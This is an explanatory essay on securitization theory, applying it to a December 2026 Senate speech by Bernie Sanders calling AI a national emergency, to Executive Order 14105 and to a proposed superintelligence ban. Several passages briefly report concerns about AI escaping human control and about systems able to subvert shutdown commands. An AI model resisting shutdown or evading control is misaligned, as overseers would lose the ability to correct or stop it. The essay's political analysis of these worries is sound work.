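# Securitization theory and the declaration of AI as a national emergency

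## What does it mean to turn an issue into a security matter?

Securitization theory is an international relations theory of how governments and publics come to treat an issue as a matter of security. It holds that no issue is a security matter by nature. An issue becomes one when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures that normal politics would forbid. Normal politics here means open debate, legislation, regulation and trade-offs under the usual rules. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the theory at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, which is why its adherents are called the Copenhagen School. Their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, gave the theory its standard form. Scholars have since applied it to migration, terrorism, organized crime and climate change.

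Securitization theory is also relevant to whether a government could declare artificial intelligence a national emergency and what would follow. In US law, a president's formal declaration of a national emergency activates powers contained in other statutes. The theory is largely about who is in a position to make such declarations and what happens when others accept them.

### A quarrel over a word

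Specialists traditionally understood security in military terms, as the state's capacity to defend itself against outside threats to its survival. By the 1980s some scholars wanted the word to cover other problems too, such as poverty, human rights and the environment. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, tied security to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that this empties the concept of meaning, because any need that can go unmet then counts as a potential security problem. He also saw a political drawback. Because the word has long been associated with defence and the state, calling pollution a security problem presents it as an attack that somebody must repel and gives the state the main role in repelling it.

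Wæver asked what people are doing when they call something a security problem. He kept the traditional core of the concept, national survival. A security problem in this sense could destroy a state's ability to govern itself, so it is treated as more important than everything else, because a state that loses that ability can't settle any other question. He took this pattern from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's account of war. Going to war is a political decision, but once the fighting starts, winning displaces the ordinary aims of politics, and each side has reason to use everything it has. The same pattern can appear without military conflict, for example when a government treats a financial crisis as a fight for the country's existence.

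Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues along a range, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, describes with quotations from their book. At one end are non-politicized issues, which don't interest governments or the public. Politicized issues are part of public policy, and governments make decisions and spend money on them within the usual procedures while opponents argue back. An issue becomes securitized when it is handled outside those procedures. Securitization, in the book's words, "frames the issue either as a special kind of politics or as above politics". A rule on how banks may use AI in lending is a politicized issue. AI would be securitized if a president could act against it in ways that the ordinary rules forbid and most people thought this proper.

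Issues move along the range in both directions, and the Copenhagen School has generally preferred moving them from emergency treatment back to normal politics, which it calls desecuritization. An issue's place on the range doesn't have to match the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, while governments since September 2001 have cited terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

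### How the process runs

Suppose a head of government announces on television that AI systems under foreign control could cripple the country's power grid within months. In the same speech, the leader asks the legislature for authority to take over private data centres without the usual court orders.

The head of government is the securitizing actor, the person or body that tries to turn an issue into a security matter. Securitizing actors usually hold some position of power, as ministers or generals do, which gives their warnings weight before anyone has checked them. The actor must also present the issue as a threat to survival that leaves no time for the normal procedure, as this speech does. A speech warning that AI does harm and needs better rules would belong to normal politics.

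Such a claim always concerns something in need of protection, which the theory calls the referent object. In the invented case it is the nation. The state is the most common choice, but Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distinguished five sectors of social life (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), and the referent object can differ between them. It may be an industry, a religious community, a local species or the planet's climate. Some speakers name humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization. An introductory text, E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, recommends asking whose security is at stake, from what, and at whose hands. For example, politicians often describe suicide terrorism as a global threat, although it threatens some populations far more than others.

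The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. Here that is primarily the legislature, and perhaps also the public. The actor wants their consent to extraordinary measures, meaning actions that the ordinary rules would not permit, such as seizing data centres without a court order. In remarks published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan summarised the formula as a big threat to something that a group of people values highly, and a resulting call for extreme measures.

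A televised speech that presents AI as an existential threat is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the audience accepts both that the threat is existential and that the proposed measures are necessary. Alarming speeches about AI are therefore evidence that securitization was attempted, but not that it succeeded.

Securitization can succeed to different degrees. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, points out that no political speech convinces an entire audience, and cites a five-step scale by Georgios Karyotis and colleagues that runs from overwhelming failure, through precarious, conflicted and durable success, to overwhelming success. He also distinguishes audiences that lend moral support, such as viewers who cheer the speech about the power grid, from audiences able to grant powers, such as legislators who vote for the seizure of data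 centres. A leader may well get one without the other. Even if the leader gets both, the policy may not work and can have very unfortunate results.

Critics have found the audience the least developed part of the theory. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) observes that in real cases a researcher often cannot tell which of several audiences mattered most, or when it consented. The picture of a speaker persuading free listeners also suits democracies better than dictatorships, but even in a democracy it fits poorly when the law lets an official act first and seek agreement afterwards.

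### Saying as doing

The Copenhagen School borrowed its idea of how words produce such effects from the British philosopher John L. Austin, whose lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin noticed that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. A person who says "I do" at the right moment of a wedding enters into a marriage by saying it. Placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship work the same way. Austin called these sentences performative utterances, and later philosophers call them speech acts.

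"I do" is neither true nor false, but saying it can fail to marry anyone, as it does at a rehearsal or before an official who has no power to conduct weddings. Austin used the term "felicity conditions" for what such an utterance needs to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure with an accepted effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely.

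Wæver treated "security" as a word of this type, writing that "the utterance itself is the act". A state representative who calls a development a security matter moves it into a special area and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. When a Polish or East German official during the Cold War called a strike or a protest a danger to the system's survival, the official was announcing what the state now felt free to do about it.

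Securitization theory explains how threats gain acceptance, without judging whether they are real. Stritzel describes this as a shift from asking whether a claim of threat is true to asking what happens because somebody made it. Showing that a government securitized AI therefore does not establish whether AI is dangerous or safe. Mainstream security scholars complain that the Copenhagen School takes threats too lightly, and some writers on climate change want more securitization of it because they think the danger warrants it. Both groups disagree with the school's preference for normal politics, but its account of how securitization happens can be correct whoever is right about the danger.

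### What makes a claim take hold

Many securitizing moves fail. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three facilitating conditions that make success more likely, adapting Austin's felicity conditions to politics.

One condition is internal to the speech, which has to follow what they call the grammar of security. In Wæver's later wording, which Stritzel cites, the marks of that grammar are survival, priority of action and urgency. In the invented speech, "cripple the power grid" presents a threat to survival, and "within months" conveys urgency. A minister who says AI will need patient supervision for decades may be describing an equally serious problem, but not in the form that opens the way to extraordinary measures.

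Another condition concerns features of the alleged threat that help or hinder securitization. Stritzel points out that this fits awkwardly with a theory that sets aside whether threats are real, because taken literally it makes the facts about a threat a cause of its securitization. Wæver later softened the condition to mean things that people have historically associated with danger. In his 1995 essay, for example, he noted that environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas the field of security grew up around contests between opposing wills, each trying to override the other. Pollution therefore fits the inherited picture of a threat poorly, however much harm it does. By the same reasoning, AI in the hands of a hostile state should be easier to securitize than AI that fails by accident.

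The remaining condition is the speaker's position of authority, and the question of who should declare an AI emergency depends on it. Wæver wrote that people articulate security "only from a specific place, in an institutional voice, by elites". He compared pressing unwanted change on a ruling elite to playing a game against an opponent who can rewrite the rules. Those who hold such power may be tempted to declare an issue a security matter simply to gain control of it. The 1998 book is milder. It describes some actors as generally accepted voices of security, and recommends that analysts specify who has that privilege in a given case.

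This kind of authority can also be lost. The main historical case in Wæver's essay is the collapse of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades those governments could present almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a danger to the system and suppress it, as a last resort with the help of allied tanks. Western politicians who worked for détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, tried to keep their demands too modest to provoke this response, but in 1989 the governments no longer responded this way. Wæver argues that neither their long-standing lack of popular legitimacy nor the dismal economy was enough to explain the sudden collapse. In his view, the elites had stopped believing in themselves, and nobody wanted to issue the call to order. He calls this a speech act failure, in which the ruling circle itself was the audience that no longer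 consented.

The episode also suggests why leaders might hesitate to declare that survival is at stake. A leader who does so and fails to persuade people has put their general authority at risk over one issue.

Other scholars think this attention to powerful speakers leaves too much out. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), finds the framework too narrow because it looks mainly at the speech of dominant actors, only at the moment they intervene, and only at the naming of threats. Lene Hansen, who works within the Copenhagen tradition, adds that the people in the greatest danger are sometimes the least able to speak of it, so a theory based on speeches overlooks them. Didier Bigo focuses more on the everyday work of security professionals than on speeches.

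### Words, or the position of the person who says them?

These complaints stem from a disagreement about what gives a security claim its force, which the founding texts do not resolve. Stritzel found the tension on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes securitization as a process in which people build a shared understanding of a threat, then states a few lines later that the utterance is itself the act. If the utterance alone is enough, it is hard to see what role the audience plays. The dispute is still open. Baele and Jalea (2022), reviewing twenty-five years of research, describe a moment of questioning, even outright doubt, about the theory.

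Wæver favors the speech-act reading. He drew on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, who held that a performative utterance can create a new situation, including the speaker's own authority. On this view, a security claim is interesting because it can break with the context in which it is made. Wæver also has a political reason for favoring this reading, because he wants to hold the speaker responsible for securitization, which he could not do if social conditions produced it automatically.

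Thierry Balzacq and Holger Stritzel defend a contextual reading of securitization. As Vuori summarizes it, Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitization is a strategic practice whose outcome depends on the circumstances, the audience's state of mind, and the power of both speaker and listener. Stritzel proposes studying the text of the threat together with the existing stories and beliefs in which it has to make sense, and with what he calls positional power, an actor's ability to shape how others understand an issue. He argues that a single speech will very rarely explain what follows from it.

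His example is organized crime in the United States, which officials came to see as a major national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. The idea drew on memories of Prohibition, Hollywood's image of the gangster with his suit and Thompson machine gun, and an old moral distrust of New York and Chicago. The main securitizing actor was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, an agency with far less public standing than the FBI. The FBI and several leading politicians doubted that a mafia-like organization existed. But the narcotics bureau had the largest collection of data on organized crime, and the Justice Department's organized crime section under Robert Kennedy had to rely on that data. The bureau also questioned witnesses in secret before the public Valachi hearings, named after their star witness, and so could influence what the country heard.

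Stritzel offers this case as an illustration, and one case cannot show how often this happens. It does count against any simple version of the authority condition. The most prestigious agency doubted the threat, but the threat was accepted anyway because a less visible body controlled the information.

In the most recent defence of the speech-act reading, Vuori concedes some of the points that critics had attacked. He relies on Austin's distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something (the illocutionary act) and what a speaker brings about *by* saying it (the perlocutionary effect). Someone who says "I promise" takes on an obligation by convention, and may also reassure the listener, though no convention guarantees that. Vuori argues that the contextual school conflates the two. Frightening or persuading a public is an effect on people's feelings, but securitization can also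 change who has which rights and duties, through convention and recognition. Context matters to his account too, because conventions need the right circumstances and others must recognize the act. He also accepts that a single utterance is rarely enough, and that the exceptions need strong codification, as when a state declares war.

The two readings lead to different expectations about the declaring body, the institution that declares or would declare an AI emergency. On the strict speech-act reading, its identity should matter little, because the words always mean exceptional treatment and a successful declaration creates its own authority. A civilian science agency that used the full language of survival and urgency should therefore trigger the same emergency mode as a defence ministry. In Vuori's version, identity matters only in that law or custom must recognize the body as entitled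 to make the declaration, just as only some people can conduct a wedding. If the body is entitled, rights and duties should change as the convention prescribes, whatever the body's habits or outlook.

On the contextual reading, the same words should have different consequences when they come from a science agency than from a defence ministry, because the two institutions have different information, associations and kinds of public trust. Vuori's account seems the better guide to the legal effect of a formal declaration of national emergency, since a statute names the office that can produce that effect. It explains much less about why legislators and the public believe the claim, or who persuaded the president to make it. Stritzel's narcotics bureau is a reason to examine the agencies that supplied the evidence as well as the office that issued the declaration.

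## What changes when someone declares AI a national emergency?

On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that artificial intelligence is a national emergency. Only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech changed no law. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) compared the speech to announcing bankruptcy in a crowded office.

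President Joe Biden had already declared a national emergency concerning AI more than three years earlier, in Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, and that emergency is still in force. The order led to limits on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum technology companies. It had the legal force that Sanders's speech lacked, but attracted far less attention. The two cases help distinguish the legal power to declare an emergency from an audience's acceptance that one exists.

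### The speech

Sanders is the securitizing actor, and the audience he needs is Congress, which he asked for "immediate and bold action". He also spoke to voters. Mullick reported in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban* (2026) that Sanders had posted his main claim on X before he reached the Senate floor.

Sanders named threats of very different sizes. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he spoke of harm to the economy, job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He then pointed to outages a few weeks earlier that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, and said these might be the start of catastrophic infrastructure breakdowns. His greatest fear was that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's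 existence.

The referent objects, the things Sanders says are threatened, therefore range from American jobs to the human species. Only extinction clearly meets the theory's requirement of a threat to survival, though the collapse of infrastructure may too. Legislatures routinely deal with unemployment and children's well-being without calling them emergencies. By including them in the same emergency as extinction, Sanders gives listeners who doubt the extinction risk other reasons to support him, but he also makes it harder to tell which danger the emergency measures are meant to address.

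Sanders holds no executive office and told the Senate that he is not an expert, so he relied on other people's authority. According to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), published on the morning of the speech, his prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction. They also cited warnings about loss of control from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and more than 1,000 scientists. Several of these people run or help to run the companies that Sanders wants to stop. Their warnings carry weight because they seem to go against their commercial interest, although a sceptic could answer that a company also benefits when people believe its product is immensely powerful.

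Sanders's key sentence began "Yes, in my view AI is a national emergency". Biden had written "I hereby declare a national emergency to deal with this threat". Biden's sentence is what Austin called a performative utterance, and "hereby" is one of its usual marks. Sanders gave an opinion and then demanded that somebody else act, although headlines reported a declaration.

He also allowed that he could be wrong and the experts' fears misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". The grammar of security usually leaves no room for such doubt. Sanders argued from precaution, which may justify stopping even when the chance of losing everything is uncertain. He drew two comparisons from everyday regulation. If a toy injured children, he said, the government would investigate the manufacturer, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the state would shut it down, yet Congress lets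 companies build and deploy AI without the most basic safeguards. He was complaining that normal politics has neglected AI, whereas a speaker who wanted to escape normal politics would more likely complain that its procedures are too slow.

### The bill he wants passed

The measures Sanders seeks are in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying either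 kind.

The bill's exact wording determines how far the ban reaches, and descriptions of the bill vary. In the Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. "Match or exceed" is a lower bar, and lawyers could argue over whether some existing systems already meet it. In the sponsors' announcement of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban includes systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests a company could keep the rest of the system.

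That agency would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to pause developing advanced AI until the department is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, they would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would monitor the most capable systems for dangerous abilities from development onward, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. A board of AI experts would advise it.

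Companies that violate or circumvent the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar say this resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

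In their September announcement, the sponsors cited recent cases of companies losing control of AI agents, including the July incident at OpenAI. They also quoted the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI had spoken of halting further development, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. On this argument, the bill would hold companies to their own commitments, a much less exceptional demand than the word "emergency" suggests.

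The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since, and no vote followed the December speech. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to introduce it again in January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November midterms, will then decide which bills get votes. Gioino reports that Sanders expects to chair the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee again. As chair, he could hold hearings on AI, but his bill went to a different committee. Even if both chambers passed the bill, President Donald Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

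### Emergency language, ordinary legislation

Sanders used the language of emergency to ask Congress to debate and vote on a bill, which is normal politics. He did not ask the president to seize data centres or bypass the courts.

The speech is still a securitizing move, but it is less clear that securitization would follow if the audience agreed. A law that Congress passes in the usual way breaks no ordinary rule of politics, so on a strict reading it cannot be an extraordinary measure. On that reading, even if Sanders succeeded completely, AI would still be a politicized issue, with very strict rules. The speech-act reading leads to much the same conclusion, because Sanders does not claim, for himself or anyone else, the special right to act that a state representative claims in Wæver's account.

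But a test based only on procedure excludes too many cases. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, by recorded votes about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few scholars would call that normal politics just because Congress voted. The sense of danger had cut the debate short and pushed aside objections that would normally have carried weight. A better test is whether the claim about survival displaced the usual argument and trade-offs, whatever the legal form of the result.

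By this test, the bill is mixed. Its permanent ban on superintelligence allows no exceptions, however large the promised benefit, and its pause makes companies stop before they know the rules. But the approval process that follows looks like ordinary regulation, and the department would presumably weigh evidence as other regulators do when they license a product. How Congress handled the bill would matter too. If committees spent months on hearings and amendments, AI would have stayed within normal politics. The same text would be evidence of securitization if a future Congress passed it in a week, after a disaster, because members thought there was no time to discuss it.

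### The emergency already in force

Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, on 9 August 2023. In it, he found that "countries of concern" were pursuing long-term strategies to gain technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities, and were removing the barriers between their civilian and military industries. Progress in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI could help them build more sophisticated weapons and break codes. Along with money, American investors were providing standing, managerial help, contacts, access to markets and further financing.

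In the order, the threat is that rival states will have AI, not AI itself. Biden wanted to slow AI development in those countries, and the order does not restrict what American laboratories may build at home. The claim that AI is already a national emergency in US law is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

Biden called the rivals' progress an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. The wording comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a president to make this finding before using the powers it grants. The declaration worked by convention, in that the right person used the required form of words and people's rights and duties changed as the statute provides, whether or not anyone felt alarmed.

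The order required the Treasury Department to write rules with two levels of restriction. Americans must notify the department of some investments in the technologies concerned, and may not make those that pose a particularly acute threat. The Treasury can demand information by subpoena, force an investor to sell a forbidden holding, refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General and exempt deals that serve the national interest. This is an extraordinary measure in the theory's sense because a president, without asking Congress for a new law, restricted how private citizens may invest their own money abroad.

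Much of the rest looks like normal administration. Biden called open investment a cornerstone of US economic policy and praised the benefits of capital moving freely across borders, so he was openly weighing those benefits against security. He required the Treasury to publish draft rules, take public comments, and later review whether the rules were working. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025, almost seventeen months after the declaration, a timetable with little apparent urgency.

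The emergency would lapse on its anniversary each August, but presidents have kept it in force by renewing it. Biden did so in *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2024), published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Trump did so in the Federal Register notices of August 2025 and 3 August 2026, the second of which extends the emergency for another year. A week after the 2026 notice was published, its web page had 664 views.

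Congress has meanwhile put the investment limits into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The existing rule covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The act will extend it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, as long as the Maduro regime governs it, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It will also cover more technologies. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write new rules, and the old ones apply until then. The act authorizes $150 million a year for the programme for two fiscal years, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). By comparison, the committee that reviews foreign investment in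 the United States had an operating budget of about $45 million in fiscal year 2025.

### Who has accepted what

The COINS Act is the strongest evidence that an audience accepted Biden's claim. Congress, which can grant powers as well as express approval, chose to continue and widen the restrictions. Both Republicans and Democrats took part. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the law. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, he said American savings had for too long helped build up China's military and economy.

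Biden's declaration may not have persuaded anyone, though. Many members of Congress already regarded China as a dangerous rival, and the order fitted that belief. Lawmakers also may not have liked governing by emergency. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes the act as intended in large part to give the programme its own legal basis, instead of leaving it to the executive's discretion. Congress can accept a threat and the measures against it but prefer to base those measures on ordinary law.

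Sanders has had no comparable success with the legislators he needs. In September Cappelletti judged that his bill was unlikely to pass, because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on even much less sweeping AI rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Its sponsors evidently think that out-of-control AI agents are a problem for government, but they have not concluded that survival requires a halt.

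The White House is further from treating AI as an emergency. Before the speech, Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI, including from Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Giella reports that Trump said he was not worried about the recent outages, and his administration maintained that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. The administration was disputing one of the few pieces of present-day evidence Sanders offered. Some lawmakers want Trump to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era panel, to examine the outages, which would be a modest, ordinary response.

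Support for Sanders comes mainly from progressives and some people inside the industry. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the September bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The conservative *Washington Examiner* headlined its report on the speech *Sanders declares AI a 'national emergency' in social media screed* (Hallas, 2026).

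The public seems more receptive than Congress, but the available figures measure different things. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It is hard to know how strong this belief is without the full question and the other answer options. "At least moderate" covers both people who are mildly uneasy and people who expect extinction. In his speech, Sanders said that 81 percent of Americans do not think Congress is doing enough to regulate AI. Faisal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*, repeats the figure but names no pollster. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows that people want more regulation, and many of them may not want a ban.

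Other evidence concerns data centres. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area, and nearly half are strongly opposed. In the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development. Sanders called this an unmistakable message to Congress. The votes do show opposition to data centres, but a person can vote against one because of its electricity use, noise or effect on the landscape without ever thinking about superintelligence. The votes were also normal politics, because people used the ballot to limit something they disliked and nobody had to suspend a rule for them to do it.

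The Politico result helps show whether people think survival is at stake, but we can't tell from any of these figures whether they would accept measures outside normal politics. Pollsters could learn more about that by asking whether the president should be able to halt AI development without a vote in Congress than by measuring again how worried people are.

No survey experiment appears to have tested whether calling AI a national emergency changes which measures the public supports. Such a study would give two randomly chosen groups the same description of an AI danger, call it a national emergency for only one of them, and compare which measures each group would support. A further version could vary the speaker, naming a president, a senator or a science agency, which would directly test the disagreement between the speech-act and contextual readings. Until somebody runs such a study,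 claims that emergency language makes the public more willing to accept harsh AI measures, or that it makes people suspicious, are guesses.

### Legal power without acceptance, and the reverse

The table sorts the two cases by whether the speaker could legally declare an emergency and whether the audience that could grant or sustain the measures accepted the claim. In both cases, that audience is Congress. The other two cells contain a possible future for Sanders's bill and a case from outside AI.

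| | Congress accepts the claim | Congress does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker has legal power to declare** | Executive Order 14105. The emergency has been in force since 2023, and Congress wrote its investment limits into law in 2025. | No AI case so far. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, Congress voted to end it, and he kept it by veto. |
| **Speaker lacks legal power to declare** | What Sanders hopes for: Congress agrees that survival is at stake and passes the ban itself. | Sanders's speech as of early December 2026. |

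Sanders's place in the table is provisional, since the speech is only days old and the new Congress has not met. His place would also be different if the audience were the public. Many people may share his fear, which gives him some moral support, but that support alone cannot pause any AI project. Executive Order 14105 is just as hard to place with the public as the audience. Few Americans seem to have noticed it, so it makes little sense to say that they accepted or rejected its claim.

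The top row fits the Copenhagen School's account poorly. In that account, an audience is supposed to grant permission for emergency measures, but Biden needed nobody's agreement at the time. Congress had in effect consented decades earlier, when it passed the emergency statutes for threats it could not yet know about. Later acceptance still matters, because it affects whether a measure lasts once a president with different views takes office. Biden's successor has renewed his measure twice.

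A senator's speech works more slowly, if it works at all. It can put superintelligence on the agenda for hearings and make other politicians take a position. Curi reads the speech as a playbook for the 2028 presidential election, in which no candidate will be able to avoid the issue. If that is right, the audience Sanders most needs to persuade may be his own party's future candidates, who will respond over several years.

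The upper right cell matters most if a future president comes to share Sanders's fears. That president could sign a declaration within a day, even if most of Congress objected. But the declaration alone would not provide the powers in Sanders's bill. The statute behind Executive Order 14105 requires a threat that comes in whole or substantial part from abroad, and the companies Sanders wants to stop are mostly American. A president would have to find a foreign source for the danger, rely on another statute, or ask Congress to pass a law, as Sanders is doing now.

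## Is AI said to threaten the nation or all of humanity?

Biden declared an emergency because rival states might use AI against the United States. Sanders's greatest fear was that AI would threaten humanity, whoever built it. In the theory's terms, they chose different referent objects, and the choice affects which measures look sensible. If the danger is that China builds superintelligence first, the United States should build it faster and keep its methods secret. But if superintelligence itself is the danger, an American company that hurries towards it increases that danger, and secrecy stops outsiders from checking how careful the company is. Restraint and agreements with rivals, including China, then look sensible.

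The same news can therefore be good or bad, depending on whom AI is said to threaten. Suppose an American laboratory announces that its systems can now do most AI research without human help. An official whose job is to protect the nation might be relieved that the breakthrough was American, while one trying to protect humanity might want the laboratory to stop.

### Securitization above the nation

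The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on states and similar groups, which readily treat one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, asked whether this focus had left out something larger. They used the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of the nation. Its referent object may be a civilization or the followers of an ideology, but in the AI debate it is usually humanity. Claims of a threat to humanity have trouble finding an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American texts on AI, suggest that this is because humanity lacks the clearly defined outsiders that a nation has, and facing outsiders strengthens a group's sense of belonging together.

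Buzan and Wæver propose four candidates for macrosecuritization: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the US-led war on terror. These make different kinds of universal claim. Each side in the Cold War held that its way of life was best for everybody, whereas campaigners on nuclear weapons and the climate point to a physical danger that everybody shares. Vuori traces all four through Chinese politics in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024). He explains that a successful macrosecuritization can take priority over smaller security issues, as the Cold War did over many local concerns in Asia.

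Vuori also points out that most countries, like the United States, have laws for national emergencies, while global emergencies mostly lack such laws, although the World Health Organization's pandemic declarations might have some potential. When international bodies declare a climate emergency, they recognize a serious threat without empowering anyone to act on it. Someone who declares an AI emergency on behalf of humanity is therefore in much the same position as Sanders in the Senate, but has to persuade several governments instead of one legislature.

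### Sears on why these attempts fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers people have created. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

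No world government exists to act for humanity, so in Sears's theory the great powers decide. Their leaders may accept either of two competing accounts of the danger, one in which humanity needs protection and one in which the nation does. If they accept the first, the great powers may agree that the shared threat takes precedence over their quarrels, but if they accept the second, each power fears the others more than it fears the shared threat. Sears named three conditions that influence the outcome: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the influence of the domestic groups behind each account, and political leaders' beliefs about threats.

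*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a memorial essay by a colleague in the field, recounts that Sears also identified the great powers by asking which states could destroy humanity. His answer was the United States, Russia and China. On that view, an agreement on AI would need very few governments to begin with, though they are among the least inclined to trust one another.

Sears surveyed ten cases and counted four as full or partial successes: the efforts against biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and nuclear winter, the prospect that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The six failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. He studied three of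 the ten in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. He reached his verdict on AI before most of the public argument about extinction.

### How much ten cases can show

Four of the survey's ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so it covers only six subjects and the cases are not ten independent tests. In all ten, somebody had tried to present the danger as a threat to humanity. That selection makes sense in a study of why such attempts fail, but it leaves out dangers that nobody tried to securitize, including any that governments dealt with through ordinary regulation. The survey therefore can't show whether humanity is safer when people make such claims than when they don't.

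Belfield questions how Sears sorted the cases. The Biological Weapons Convention is an odd success, because the Soviet Union cheated on it and ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also asks about the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Counting the convention as a failure and adding the missile limits as a success would give four successes in eleven cases, so the tally would hardly change. But it would still weaken the theory, because the convention is the only success among the three cases Sears studied in depth, and without it he has no detailed example of the great powers choosing humanity.

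His definition of failure is also a problem. States could hardly neutralize a danger of this size without the great powers, so saying that an attempt failed comes close to saying that the great powers did not agree. The finding that consensus separates the successes from the failures is then partly true by definition. The theory also offers an account of why the great powers agree or don't, but the cause could run in either direction. Leaders may become rivals over a technology because somebody persuaded them to see it in national terms, or they may talk in national terms because they are already rivals. Sears included the distribution of power among his conditions, so he evidently thought the national account was partly a product of rivalry. If it is mostly a product of rivalry, talking differently about AI will change little.

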